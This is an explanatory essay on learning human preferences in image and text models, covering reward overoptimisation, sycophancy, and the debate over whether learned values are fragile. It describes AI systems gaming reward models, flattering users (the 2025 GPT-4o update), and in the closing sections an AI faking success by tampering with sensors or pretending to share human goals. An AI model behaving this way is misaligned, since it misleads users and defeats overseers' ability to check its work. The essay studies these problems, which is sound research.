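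After rescaling, ideal curation for t rounds gives p0 × exp(t × r), and ideal tuning gives p0 × exp(r ÷ β). Ferbach and colleagues point out that these are the same when β = 1/t. For example, if each round of picking favourites doubles the ratio of mountains to cities, ten rounds turn equal numbers into a ratio of 1,024 to 1, and so does tuning with β = 0.1.

This equivalence requires many candidates per choice, a fixed reward and networks that learn perfectly. Under those conditions, a model trained only to imitate its data can match one trained explicitly to please people. We therefore can't tell from the imitative loss alone whether a model reflects a preference, because that also depends on how people selected the data.

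Even in the ideal case, a tuned model's likelihood depends on the original frequencies as well as the reward. Suppose one kind of picture starts out 1,000 times rarer than another, and its reward is higher by ln 2. Each round of tuning doubles its relative frequency, so it takes ten rounds to become the more common kind. This is why Direct Preference Optimization divides the tuned model's probability by the original model's.

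Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 human comparisons to train a model to continue text in a positive or descriptive style, and they used 60,000 for summaries. The summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. People rated these summaries very highly, but the researchers suspected that the raters relied on simple rules of thumb.

The number of comparisons has since grown greatly. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an image reward model trained on about 5 million pairs of votes on the output of more than 100 generators. Its developers first removed votes from people who seemed careless and prompts they considered poor, so they also chose whose preferences counted. The reward covers general appeal but doesn't explicitly check whether an image matches its prompt, so they added separate scores for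 that. They also added a penalty for tricks that raise the reward without improving the picture.

### Fine-tuning on chosen authors

Developers can also express a preference by choosing whom a model should imitate. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested such imitation in literary prose. They asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts degree to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, with examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of these authors, one author at a time, and had it write passages too.

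Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. The readers were 28 experts with the same degree as the writers and 516 other people with a college education. The table converts the study's odds ratios into the percentage of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage.

| AI method | Question | Experts | Other readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
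| Prompting | Better written? | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuning | Closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning | Better written? | 58% | 70% |

The experts clearly disliked the prompted models' writing but slightly preferred the fine-tuned models' writing. The other readers already preferred the prompted models' writing, and fine-tuning strengthened that preference. These readers agreed with one another much less than the experts did. On writing quality, their kappa was 0.08 for prompted text and 0.12 for fine-tuned text, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 among the experts.

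Part of the improvement probably came from removing stylistic features common in chatbot writing. An automatic detector identified 97 per cent of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose passages that the detector flagged, and stylistic features, especially clichés, accounted for about 16 per cent of this effect. After fine-tuning, the contribution of these features was too small to distinguish from zero. The number of books an author had written made little difference.

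Fine-tuning on books rewards a model for predicting an author's next word and uses no reader comparisons. Human preference entered through the choice of authors, whom publishers, critics and prize juries had already selected. The experiment doesn't show that imitation alone is enough, because ChatGPT had already been tuned. The AI also competed with human writers imitating someone else's style, not with the authors themselves, and a short passage doesn't test whether a model can write a coherent novel.

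### Preference scores during pretraining

Filtering discards text, and tuning usually comes after a model has learned from text that people dislike. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead scored the text before pretraining and tried five ways of using the scores. The first was filtering. The second, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of badly scored text. The third multiplies the loss on each sentence by exp(R ÷ β), where R is the sentence's score. For single sentences, the best fit under this loss is the data distribution multiplied by exp(R ÷ β), which has the same form as the optimum of preference tuning. The fourth is a variant of the third that also estimates the expected score at each token.

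The most successful method was conditional training, which puts a label meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line of code and then trains the model with ordinary next-token prediction. To generate text, the program gives the model the "good" label to continue from. In the ideal case, this produces the same distribution as training only on good text, but the model can also learn grammar and facts from the bad text.

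Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters to avoid offensive language and personal information and to follow a style guide for Python code. A classifier gave the ordinary model's text an average probability of 0.0141 of being offensive. Conditional training reduced this to 0.0011, with little loss of performance on other tasks. It also worked as well as or better than ordinary pretraining followed by tuning on the same kind of feedback. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports two cases in which other methods did better than conditional training. Unlikelihood training was better at avoiding offensive language in response to hostile prompts, and filtering produced better results on a coding test.

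Automatic tools supplied the "human preferences" in these experiments. People had labelled comments to train the classifier for offensive language, but a program scored the code by counting breaches of the style guide. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses a similar method, inserting warning tags into unsafe text so that a program can later steer away from continuations in which the model predicts a tag.

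More recent work extends conditional training to quality in general. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model score documents for writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. They put a label from "low" to "high" before the documents (in one experiment, only before the mathematics and code) and trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Its average test score rose from 43.1 to 48.7. In further training runs, the method matched the performance of standard training with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used for scoring. The trained model had learned what the scoring model rated highly, but it performed much like an ordinary model unless the prompt began with a label.

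Adding such labels also has some theoretical support. For a simplified statistical setting, *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) shows when quality labels improve the rate at which a model learns a distribution.

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta moved further from imitation in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026). Their method splits a document into an opening and the next 128 tokens. A judge model, instructed to pick the more coherent continuation, compares the original with a rewritten version and with attempts by the model being trained, and training favours the winner. When used to further train a small Llama 2 model, the method won up to 86.3 per cent of quality comparisons against standard pretraining.

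The researchers trained one of their judges by having another model deliberately spoil passages of existing text, then rewarding the judge for choosing the originals. At first the judge tended to choose continuations that felt complete over those that fitted the context, but it did so less after training. "Coherent" here roughly means "like the original rather than the spoiled version", so the standard still comes from the source text and the model that spoiled it.

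In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025) trained a flow-matching image model with seven scores for each training image as extra input. The scores covered qualities such as attractiveness, user preference and agreement with the caption. The flow-matching loss stayed the same. The model reached the ordinary model's final attractiveness score 19 times faster.

The choice of scores made a large difference. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt describes, the ordinary model scored 52, the model given all seven scores scored 57, and a model given only the attractiveness score scored 33. Users can set each score separately when they generate an image. In a version trained partly on AI-written captions, lowering the requested attractiveness from the maximum to 0.625 raised the GenEval result from 68 to 75.

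## What goes wrong when a model is tuned to please people?

Dufour and colleagues' attractiveness score did not measure whether a picture matched the user's request. Every measure of what people like leaves something out, and the omissions matter more the more developers train a model to raise its score.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

A reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, so tuning can keep raising its score after the output has started to get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. To find where the decline starts, they would have to keep asking people to judge the output during tuning, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second reward model in place of human judges.

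"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called them the gold reward. This model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models, called proxies, learned from 90,000 of these choices. The researchers then optimized the answers of GPT-3 models for the proxy's score and recorded both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

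One way to use a proxy is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As n grows, the chosen answers move further from what the model normally writes. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the two, the gold reward closely followed

gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The gold reward peaks when d is a ÷ 2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. Because the KL divergence is d², a developer who allows four times the best amount of divergence ends up with no gain at all. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it still held at 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, led to a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d.

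Random errors in the proxy can shrink the gain in gold reward, but they can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold reward plus an independent error that varies just as much, and both follow a bell curve. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy will then average 1 point above the mean on the gold reward. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy has to go wrong on outputs unlike its training examples. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length, and tuning can then produce answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

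Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They recommend collecting comparisons of the latest outputs during tuning and training a new reward model on them. The problem also occurs in tuning without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

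In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a similar design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the n that gave each proxy its highest gold reward. This peak reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. To double the square root of log M, a developer with 600 comparisons would need 600⁴, or about 130 billion.

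Their theory explains why progress is so slow. Each comparison only provides information about the two answers in it, so M comparisons allow an informed choice among at most 2M answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N random answers is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average, and each further gain requires many times more answers. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted the results almost as well as √(log M), so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns.

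Overoptimised image models make mistakes that anyone can see. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned an open image generator, Janus-Pro, on different scores, including HPS, which learned from people's choices between images. Tuning on HPS made colours more vivid until the pictures looked oversaturated, and the model's results collapsed soon after 1,200 training steps. Tuning on an object detector, which checks whether the requested objects are present, led to simple scenes and lower attractiveness scores. The generator drew deformed objects, duplicated limbs and blends such as a human body with a bear's head under every score tested.

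The scores barely detect these faults. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one visibly flawed one. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53 per cent of pairs, and a score for attractiveness did so in only 42 per cent. The researchers then built a flaw detector from a vision-language model and about 200 example images, and it was right 80 per cent of the time. On a benchmark called WISE, the untuned model's realism was 0.36. Tuning on HPS alone raised it to 0.45, and tuning on both HPS and the detector raised it to 0.58. Adding the detector also lowered the model's attractiveness score from 0.61 to 0.55.

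In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the problem to GRPO, a common training method that generates a group of images for each prompt. It calculates each image's "advantage" by dividing the difference between its score and the group's average by the group's standard deviation. If four images score 0.301, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.299, the best one gets an advantage of 1.41. It would get the same advantage if the scores were 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so training responds as strongly to a meaningless difference as to a large one. With one reward model, scores kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark.

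Wang and colleagues instead compare the images in pairs and reward each image according to the share of comparisons it wins. They found that this substantially reduced reward hacking. But if the judge consistently chose slightly darker images, training with this method would still make the generator's images darker.

Other remedies have limits too. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a generator late in tuning added unrequested people and drifted towards an animated style. KL constraints delayed these changes but did not prevent them. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that stopping early avoids the collapse but does not remove its cause. *NormGuard* (2026) lists several newer approaches, including larger reward models and, in place of preference scores, detectors that track photorealism more closely.

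### One taste for everyone

A reward model can cause problems even when it describes average taste correctly, because some users want something else. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* by asking image generators for pictures that most people would consider bad.

The researchers took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and had a language model rewrite them to ask for qualities such as blur, gloom or clashing colours. Each generator made one picture from the original caption and another from the rewritten one. The researchers then used HPSv3, a later version of HPS, to score both pictures against the original caption. A much lower score for the second picture suggests that the generator followed the rewritten caption.

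| Generator | Tuned towards | Fall in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Probably general taste | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | General taste (more strongly) | 1.1 |
| Flux Krea | One team's own taste | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting model | 5.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tuned | PickScore, a preference score | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | Not stated | 9.4 |

DanceFlux did worst. About 64 per cent of the time, its picture for the rewritten caption matched that caption no better than its ordinary picture did. The evidence is weaker for the version of Stable Diffusion tuned on PickScore. Its pictures stayed more attractive than the starting model's, but it did not follow the rewritten captions significantly less often.

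Guo and colleagues also tested whether reward models could identify which of the two pictures matched the rewritten caption. HPSv3 picked the correct picture only 38 per cent of the time, worse than chance, while PickScore did so 85 per cent of the time. CLIP and BLIP, which match images with text and have had no preference tuning, scored 91 and 97 per cent, so the captions were not too hard for such programs. A language model supplied the correct answers, and its labels agreed well with people's (kappa 0.80).

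The reward model HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* a score of 5.23, whereas typical attractive AI-generated images score around 10 to 15. About 10,000 other real artworks scored lower than AI-generated images, and some reward models even scored them below the output of early generators. These reward models were trained mainly on photographs and AI-generated images, so the low scores may partly reflect a shortage of paintings in the training data. Guo and colleagues accept this, but they argue that tuning a generator on such scores will discourage the styles of these artworks, whatever the cause of the scores.

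They also concede that an average preference exists, "merely in a statistical sense", and that the reward models are doing what their developers intended. They object to letting the average override an explicit request. A default of pleasing the majority needn't apply when a user asks for something different, even if it is sensible otherwise. Nano Banana can evidently produce both kinds of picture.

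Reward models can also get average taste wrong. Many of them are built on CLIP or BLIP, and Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), argue that this makes them undervalue detail. They approximate CLIP's score as

shared information ÷ √(information in the text × information in the image)

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and a picture shows exactly those 4. The picture's score is 4 ÷ √(4 × 4), or 1. A picture that adds 12 units of texture, lighting and background scores 4 ÷ √(4 × 16), or 0.5. A weak generator can still improve by learning to include everything in the prompt. A strong one already does, so it can raise its score only by leaving out detail, which makes its pictures sparse. When Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP's score, the model's attractiveness score fell from 6.29 to 5.18.

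The researchers trained a replacement score that doesn't penalise additional detail. In tests, it rated the more detailed picture higher every time, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had labelled those pictures as better when they built the dataset. On pairs from an existing set of human preferences, it matched the human choice 66 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for PickScore. PickScore also rated the more detailed picture higher in 75 per cent of cases, so not every preference score is strongly biased towards sparse images.

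### Lost variety

Preference tuning also tends to make a model's outputs more alike. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace part of this to the people who rate text. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar, and the researchers argue that raters therefore favour more typical wording even when two answers are equally good. They represent this by adding a term to the reward:

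r = true quality + α × log p0

where p0 is the original model's probability for the answer. Since ideal tuning multiplies p0 by exp(r ÷ β), the tuned probability is proportional to

p0^(1 + α ÷ β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

A positive α therefore has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, the power is 2, which matches a temperature of 0.5. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α at about 0.6 by comparing answers that raters had judged equally correct. With that estimate and β = 0.1, the power would be about 7. If three equally good words had shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, the most common word's share would then rise to more than 99.9 per cent.

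Users can recover some of this variety by asking for several answers with their probabilities instead of just one. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, so tuning evidently hadn't erased the alternatives.

The form of the KL penalty could matter as well. Suppose a tuned model stops producing a kind of picture that made up 10 per cent of the original model's output, and otherwise keeps the same proportions. The usual penalty for this is −log 0.9, or only 0.11 nats. If we swap the two models in the formula, the penalty becomes infinite. In *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization* (2025), Sun, Xia and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with both forms and several others. The table shows some of their results. ImageReward is a preference score, and entropy here measures the detail within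 a single picture.

| Penalty | ImageReward | Similarity between pictures | Entropy within a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.17 | 0.799 | 7.25 |
| Usual KL | 0.62 | 0.846 | 7.54 |
| KL with the models swapped | 0.55 | 0.844 | 7.51 |
| α-divergence (α = 0.6) | 0.49 | 0.839 | 7.46 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.63 | 0.847 | 7.54 |

Tuning made the pictures' subjects more alike but added detail to each picture. The penalties that preserved more variety of subject led to lower preference scores. Sun and colleagues recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it had the best preference scores and did well on most other measures of diversity, although its pictures were the most similar by the measure in the table. The choice of penalty made much less difference than tuning itself. Swapping the models hardly helped, even though in theory it should prevent any kind of picture from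 being dropped. All of these scores came from programs, not people.

### Less human-like text

Next-token training moves a model towards human writing, but later tuning can move it away again. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025) gave models the openings of human texts and compared their continuations with the originals on dozens of grammatical and rhetorical features. Models tuned to follow instructions differed more from human writers than base models did, and the differences persisted in larger models.

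The tuned models used present participial clauses, as in "The door opened, revealing a garden", two to five times as often as people did. They also used more nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" or "awareness". Both features pack a lot of information into a sentence and are typical of formal prose, so a model that overuses them can sound the same whether it is chatting or writing a report.

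This comparison doesn't show that people's ratings caused the change, because developers usually train a model on example answers before they tune it on ratings, and the style could come from either stage. Sounding less human may not be a fault either, since people who want a quick explanation may prefer tidy, formal prose to the average person's writing. But in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, experts disliked the prompted models' literary prose while other readers did not, so the style may depend considerably on whose ratings developers use for tuning.

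### Flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

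The update added a reward based on whether users gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Its automatic tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' positive response. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, attributes the problem to an overemphasis on short-term feedback. Both accounts give the company's own early assessment, without data that would let others check it.

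*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a small bias among raters can grow during tuning. For example, a user might state a false belief that the original model agrees with 30 per cent of the time. If raters' preference for agreement adds ln 2 to the reward, ideal tuning with β = 1 doubles the odds of agreement relative to correction, and the model agrees 46 per cent of the time. With β = 0.25, the odds are multiplied by 16, and the model agrees 87 per cent of the time. If the original model never agreed with the belief, ideal tuning would not make it start.

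Stronger tuning can even reverse the effect of a reward that favours correction on average. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and one in ten, perhaps an especially charming one, has a reward of 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.5, so mild tuning (β = 10) makes agreement slightly less common. Stronger tuning (β = 1) multiplies the probability of the charming answers by exp(5), or about 148, before rescaling. Agreement then becomes much more common, which a developer who tested only mild tuning would miss.

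Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards were often higher for agreement, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tested. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. The penalty is the smallest correction that stops tuning from making a model more sycophantic than it was before, so the model can still learn from the rest of the preference data.

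In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen AI understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people also had more trust in a sycophantic model's competence and integrity, although it could harm their judgement.

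In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with three different personas and without one. The objective persona put accuracy ahead of agreement but had instructions to stay respectful. The other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to TruthfulQA questions, the model was right 81.9 per cent of the time with the objective persona, 59.6 per cent without a persona and 8.7 per cent with the strongly sycophantic one.

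About 400 people then used one of the four versions to discuss topics such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary model. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary model. This may be because the ordinary model was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time on one test. Another AI model graded the finished emails, and their quality did not differ significantly between the groups.

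These results suggest that people give lower ratings to a model that disagrees with them, but don't necessarily give higher ratings as flattery increases. However, the objective version may have differed from the others in tone as well as accuracy. People might have rated it higher if it had made the same corrections more warmly.

### Mistaken ratings or the wrong target?

Better measurement could fix some of these failures. People can see that a limb is in the wrong place, so a reward model that misses it has failed to learn their preference. But Gao and colleagues distinguish the gap between the reward model and people's ratings from the gap between those ratings and what people really want. Their experiment can't measure the second gap because it treats the gold reward as the truth, and Aouad and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation. More comparisons would make a reward model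 better at predicting ratings, including the ratings of people who favour flattery.

Accurate ratings can still lead to a model whose outputs are too similar, because raters usually compare two outputs at a time and variety is a property of many outputs together. Someone might choose the same joke over another every time a researcher asked, yet not want to hear it ten times. Developers could instead ask people to compare sets of outputs.

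Flattery is harder to classify. Someone who chooses an AI because it makes them feel understood may be reporting their experience correctly. Yet Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. People can sincerely enjoy agreement in a conversation and still want an assistant that corrects them, so it is unclear which preference should count.

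*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that more preference data can't solve this. To say which of two answers is better, a rater must combine many considerations into one choice, and agreement with the user tends to correlate with apparent quality. A reward model trained only on these choices can't distinguish a preference for quality from a preference for agreement. This is a good reason to doubt a single overall rating, but the argument goes too far if it means that comparisons are useless. Researchers can ask about accuracy and tone separately, or use a penalty like the one Shapira and colleagues propose. That penalty requires someone to decide that agreeing with false beliefs is bad, a judgement the original ratings don't supply.

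In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the basic target of alignment. They argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, that a ranking of outcomes leaves much of this out, and that some values can't be traded off on a single scale. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate these standards. We already judge doctors by the standards of their role. A good doctor tells patients about a serious illness even if they would rate a more reassuring doctor higher that day.

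There are strong practical reasons to keep preference data. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred a small tuned model to a base model more than 100 times larger, and those ratings reflected real improvements in following instructions. Even after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said users' ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A standard written without such evidence could easily reflect only what the people who wrote it like, which is the complaint Guo and colleagues make about image generators.

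The two approaches also overlap, because developers would have to ask people which standards they accept, perhaps by having them choose between rules after seeing the results of each. Those choices would be preferences too, but about how an assistant should treat people in general. Someone who gives a thumbs-down to an unwelcome correction could still vote for a rule that requires such corrections.

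## Does learning faces and prose show that human values can be learned too?

One way to find out what people value is to ask them to vote on rules. Another is to train a network to learn their values from examples, as generators learned faces and prose. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether the generators' success makes learning values from examples more likely to work.

The older, pessimistic view was that human value is fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2009 that if someone writes a formula for what people want and leaves out just one part, the future that scores highest may be almost worthless. For example, if the formula leaves out boredom, the highest-scoring future might be a single excellent moment repeated again and again.

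Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense. ("X-risk" means existential risk, here the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future.) A face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face, but networks trained on photographs don't leave noses out. Almost none of the GAN portraits on the website This Person Does Not Exist had blatantly odd anatomy. Grace thinks adults who try to write down human values from memory, which was closer to the plan in 2009, can forget boredom in the way a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose.

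Getting something slightly wrong can be much less harmful than leaving it out. Suppose a life has room for ten moments, and there are ten kinds of moment, worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. Boredom halves the value of a kind of moment each time it is repeated. The table shows which life scores highest under each of three formulas.

| Value of a repeat in the formula | Life with the highest score | True value of that life |
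|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time before (correct) | Seven kinds of moment, three of them twice | 62.5 |
| 60% (slightly wrong) | Six kinds, four of them twice | 62.0 |
| 100% (no boredom) | The best kind, ten times | 20.0 |

Yudkowsky's examples resemble the formula without boredom. Grace expects a network trained on plenty of data to make errors more like the 60 per cent one.

She also argues that small errors may not matter much. People's values differ, and might still differ after long reflection, so "human values" cover a range. If an AI system's values fall within that range, the future it brings about should on average be no worse than one shaped by some other person. She cautions that a network with too few examples will learn less accurately, and that training might accidentally produce a system that has quite different goals and only pretends to share ours.

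Generators are good evidence that a network can learn a complicated human concept without missing a major part of it, which people once doubted. In 2008 Yudkowsky dismissed the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves, but DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess roughly that way.

The evidence is less direct for values. Nearly every picture in a collection of portraits shows a whole face, nose included, but no collection contains whole futures, each marked with how good it is. A network would have to learn values from what people write and do, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer what someone wants. Still, it would be surprising if a network trained on a large part of the internet failed to learn that people dislike boredom, because they complain about it so often.

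### The most face-like image

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, accepted in his reply to Grace that AI systems can work out what a face is. But he objected that if you ask one for the most face-like thing possible, the result doesn't look much like a human face, and said he would take notice when it did.

"Most face-like" could mean the image that a generator is most likely to produce. One of Grace's defenders tested something close to this by setting the random input of a face generator, StyleGAN2-ADA, to all zeros. This is the most probable input because each number in it follows a bell curve centred on zero. The generator produced an ordinary face.

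However, the most probable input doesn't necessarily produce the most probable image. A generator can turn many different inputs into nearly the same picture, which makes that picture more likely than if only one input produced it. When Karczewski and colleagues searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest probability, they found blank images, cartoons and blurs.

The test is better evidence that StyleGAN2's generator can produce a normal face from an input unlike any it received in training. The test used an input of all zeros, whereas the random inputs used in training have 512 numbers and nearly always lie about √512, or 22.6, units from zero.

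Soares may instead have meant the image that gets the highest score from a network that recognises faces. A program can look for such an image by starting with random pixels and repeatedly changing them to raise the score. Both sides agreed that this produces bizarre pictures.

Once a GAN's generator matches the data, an ideal discriminator gives every face the same score. A real discriminator's scores will still differ, partly because the generator has faults and partly because the discriminator makes errors. A search through all possible images for the highest score can easily end at an image that the discriminator scores wrongly, since most possible images are unlike anything in its training data.

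Grace's defenders objected that nobody makes pictures this way. Generators draw samples, and during GAN training the discriminator keeps learning, so the generator can't exploit the same error for long. Her critics answered that people avoid the method because it fails. They think a powerful AI system would have to use a similar method, because it would search for the plan or the world with the highest score.

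### Sampling faces and scoring worlds

The critics mainly argued that a face generator and a measure of human values are different kinds of function. The generator turns random numbers into a picture that resembles its training data. The measure takes a description of a possible world and returns a score for how good that world is. We want the score for choosing between worlds, so it has to remain accurate when a system searches for the world that scores highest.

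How accurate it must be depends on the kind of error. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who wrote a response to Grace, agree with her that some small errors are harmless. Let U(s) be the true value of a world s and U′(s) the learned score, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If s* is the best world and s′ is the one with the highest learned score, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε

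If a score from 0 to 100 is never wrong by more than 1 point, the option with the highest score is at most 2 points worse than the best option. If we could learn human values this accurately, their fragility would hardly matter.

But training usually reduces the average error, and a low average doesn't rule out a few very large errors. Suppose a score is exactly right for all but one world in a million, and that world is scored at 1,000 points although it is worth nothing. The average error is only 0.001 points. The table shows how often a system would end up with a worthless world if it compared randomly chosen worlds and took the highest-scoring one.

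| Worlds compared | Chance of choosing a worthless one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A face generator is like a system that looks at one world. If one in a million of its pictures is green goo, a user will almost never see it. Jenner and Treutlein expect errors in learned values to be dangerous, with the score nearly right in familiar situations but badly wrong in some others. Experiments on overoptimisation, in which a reward model's score kept rising while quality fell, show that this can happen with models trained on preferences.

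One of Grace's defenders suggested that an AI system could also plan by sampling. A diffusion model would propose realistic plans, and a second network would steer it towards good ones, much as a written description steers an image generator. The system would then draw from

P(plan | approved) = P(plan) × P(approved | plan) ÷ P(approved)

This avoids a search for the highest score, but it still depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge approves every excellent plan and wrongly approves one in 10,000 of the others. If one proposed plan in 1,000 is excellent, 91 per cent of the approved plans will be excellent. If only one in a million is excellent, the figure falls to 1 per cent. The rarer the thing we want, the more accurate the judge has to be. Faces are an easy case, because almost every picture in a collection of portraits shows a good face.

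Sampling also keeps the results close to the training data. One critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces, even if a good face classifier steered it. Nobody in the discussion tested this. The equivalent for planning would be a goal that nobody has achieved, such as preventing all diseases. A model that only imitates human decisions would rarely find a plan that people wouldn't think of, and it would repeat their mistakes.

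The defender replied that a planner could learn from both simulated futures and human examples, and that developers could keep retraining the judge as the planner improved. Gao and colleagues recommended much the same for reward models. But retraining only works if people can tell which of the new plans are good.

### Can people judge the result?

In a conversation about Grace's essay, Ronny Fernandez found her argument about values the strongest part, while Ege Erdil thought it was among the weakest. Both thought it mattered that people can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly but can't judge every action an AI system takes in the world.

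"Almost perfectly" is true if the test is whether a picture looks like a human face, but not if the test is whether it can be told apart from a photograph. People in Miller and colleagues' experiment mistook StyleGAN2's faces for real ones, but a classifier could tell the difference. So even with faces, training can produce output that looks real to people and still differs measurably from the real thing. This rarely matters to someone who only wants a convincing portrait.

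With most other goals, looking right isn't enough. Fernandez gave the example of an AI system that has to keep a diamond safe in a room. If the owners check on the diamond through a camera, a thief could take it and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. Even a perfect prediction of what people would say about the camera's picture would still give a high score after the theft. Jenner and Treutlein worry about a more general version, where an AI system takes over all the sensors and makes everything appear fine. One of Grace's critics added that faking success at a very hard task may be easier than achieving it, so developers must make the deception at least as difficult as the task.

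*What does it mean for correct operation to rely on transfer learning* describes a similar problem with a program that estimates the answers to calculations. Its developers can check it on calculations they can do, but they want to use it on ones too hard for them, so they have to hope that what works on the easy problems also works on the hard ones. Learned preferences don't always transfer in this way. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on comparisons of maths answers did hardly better than guessing on chat and code.

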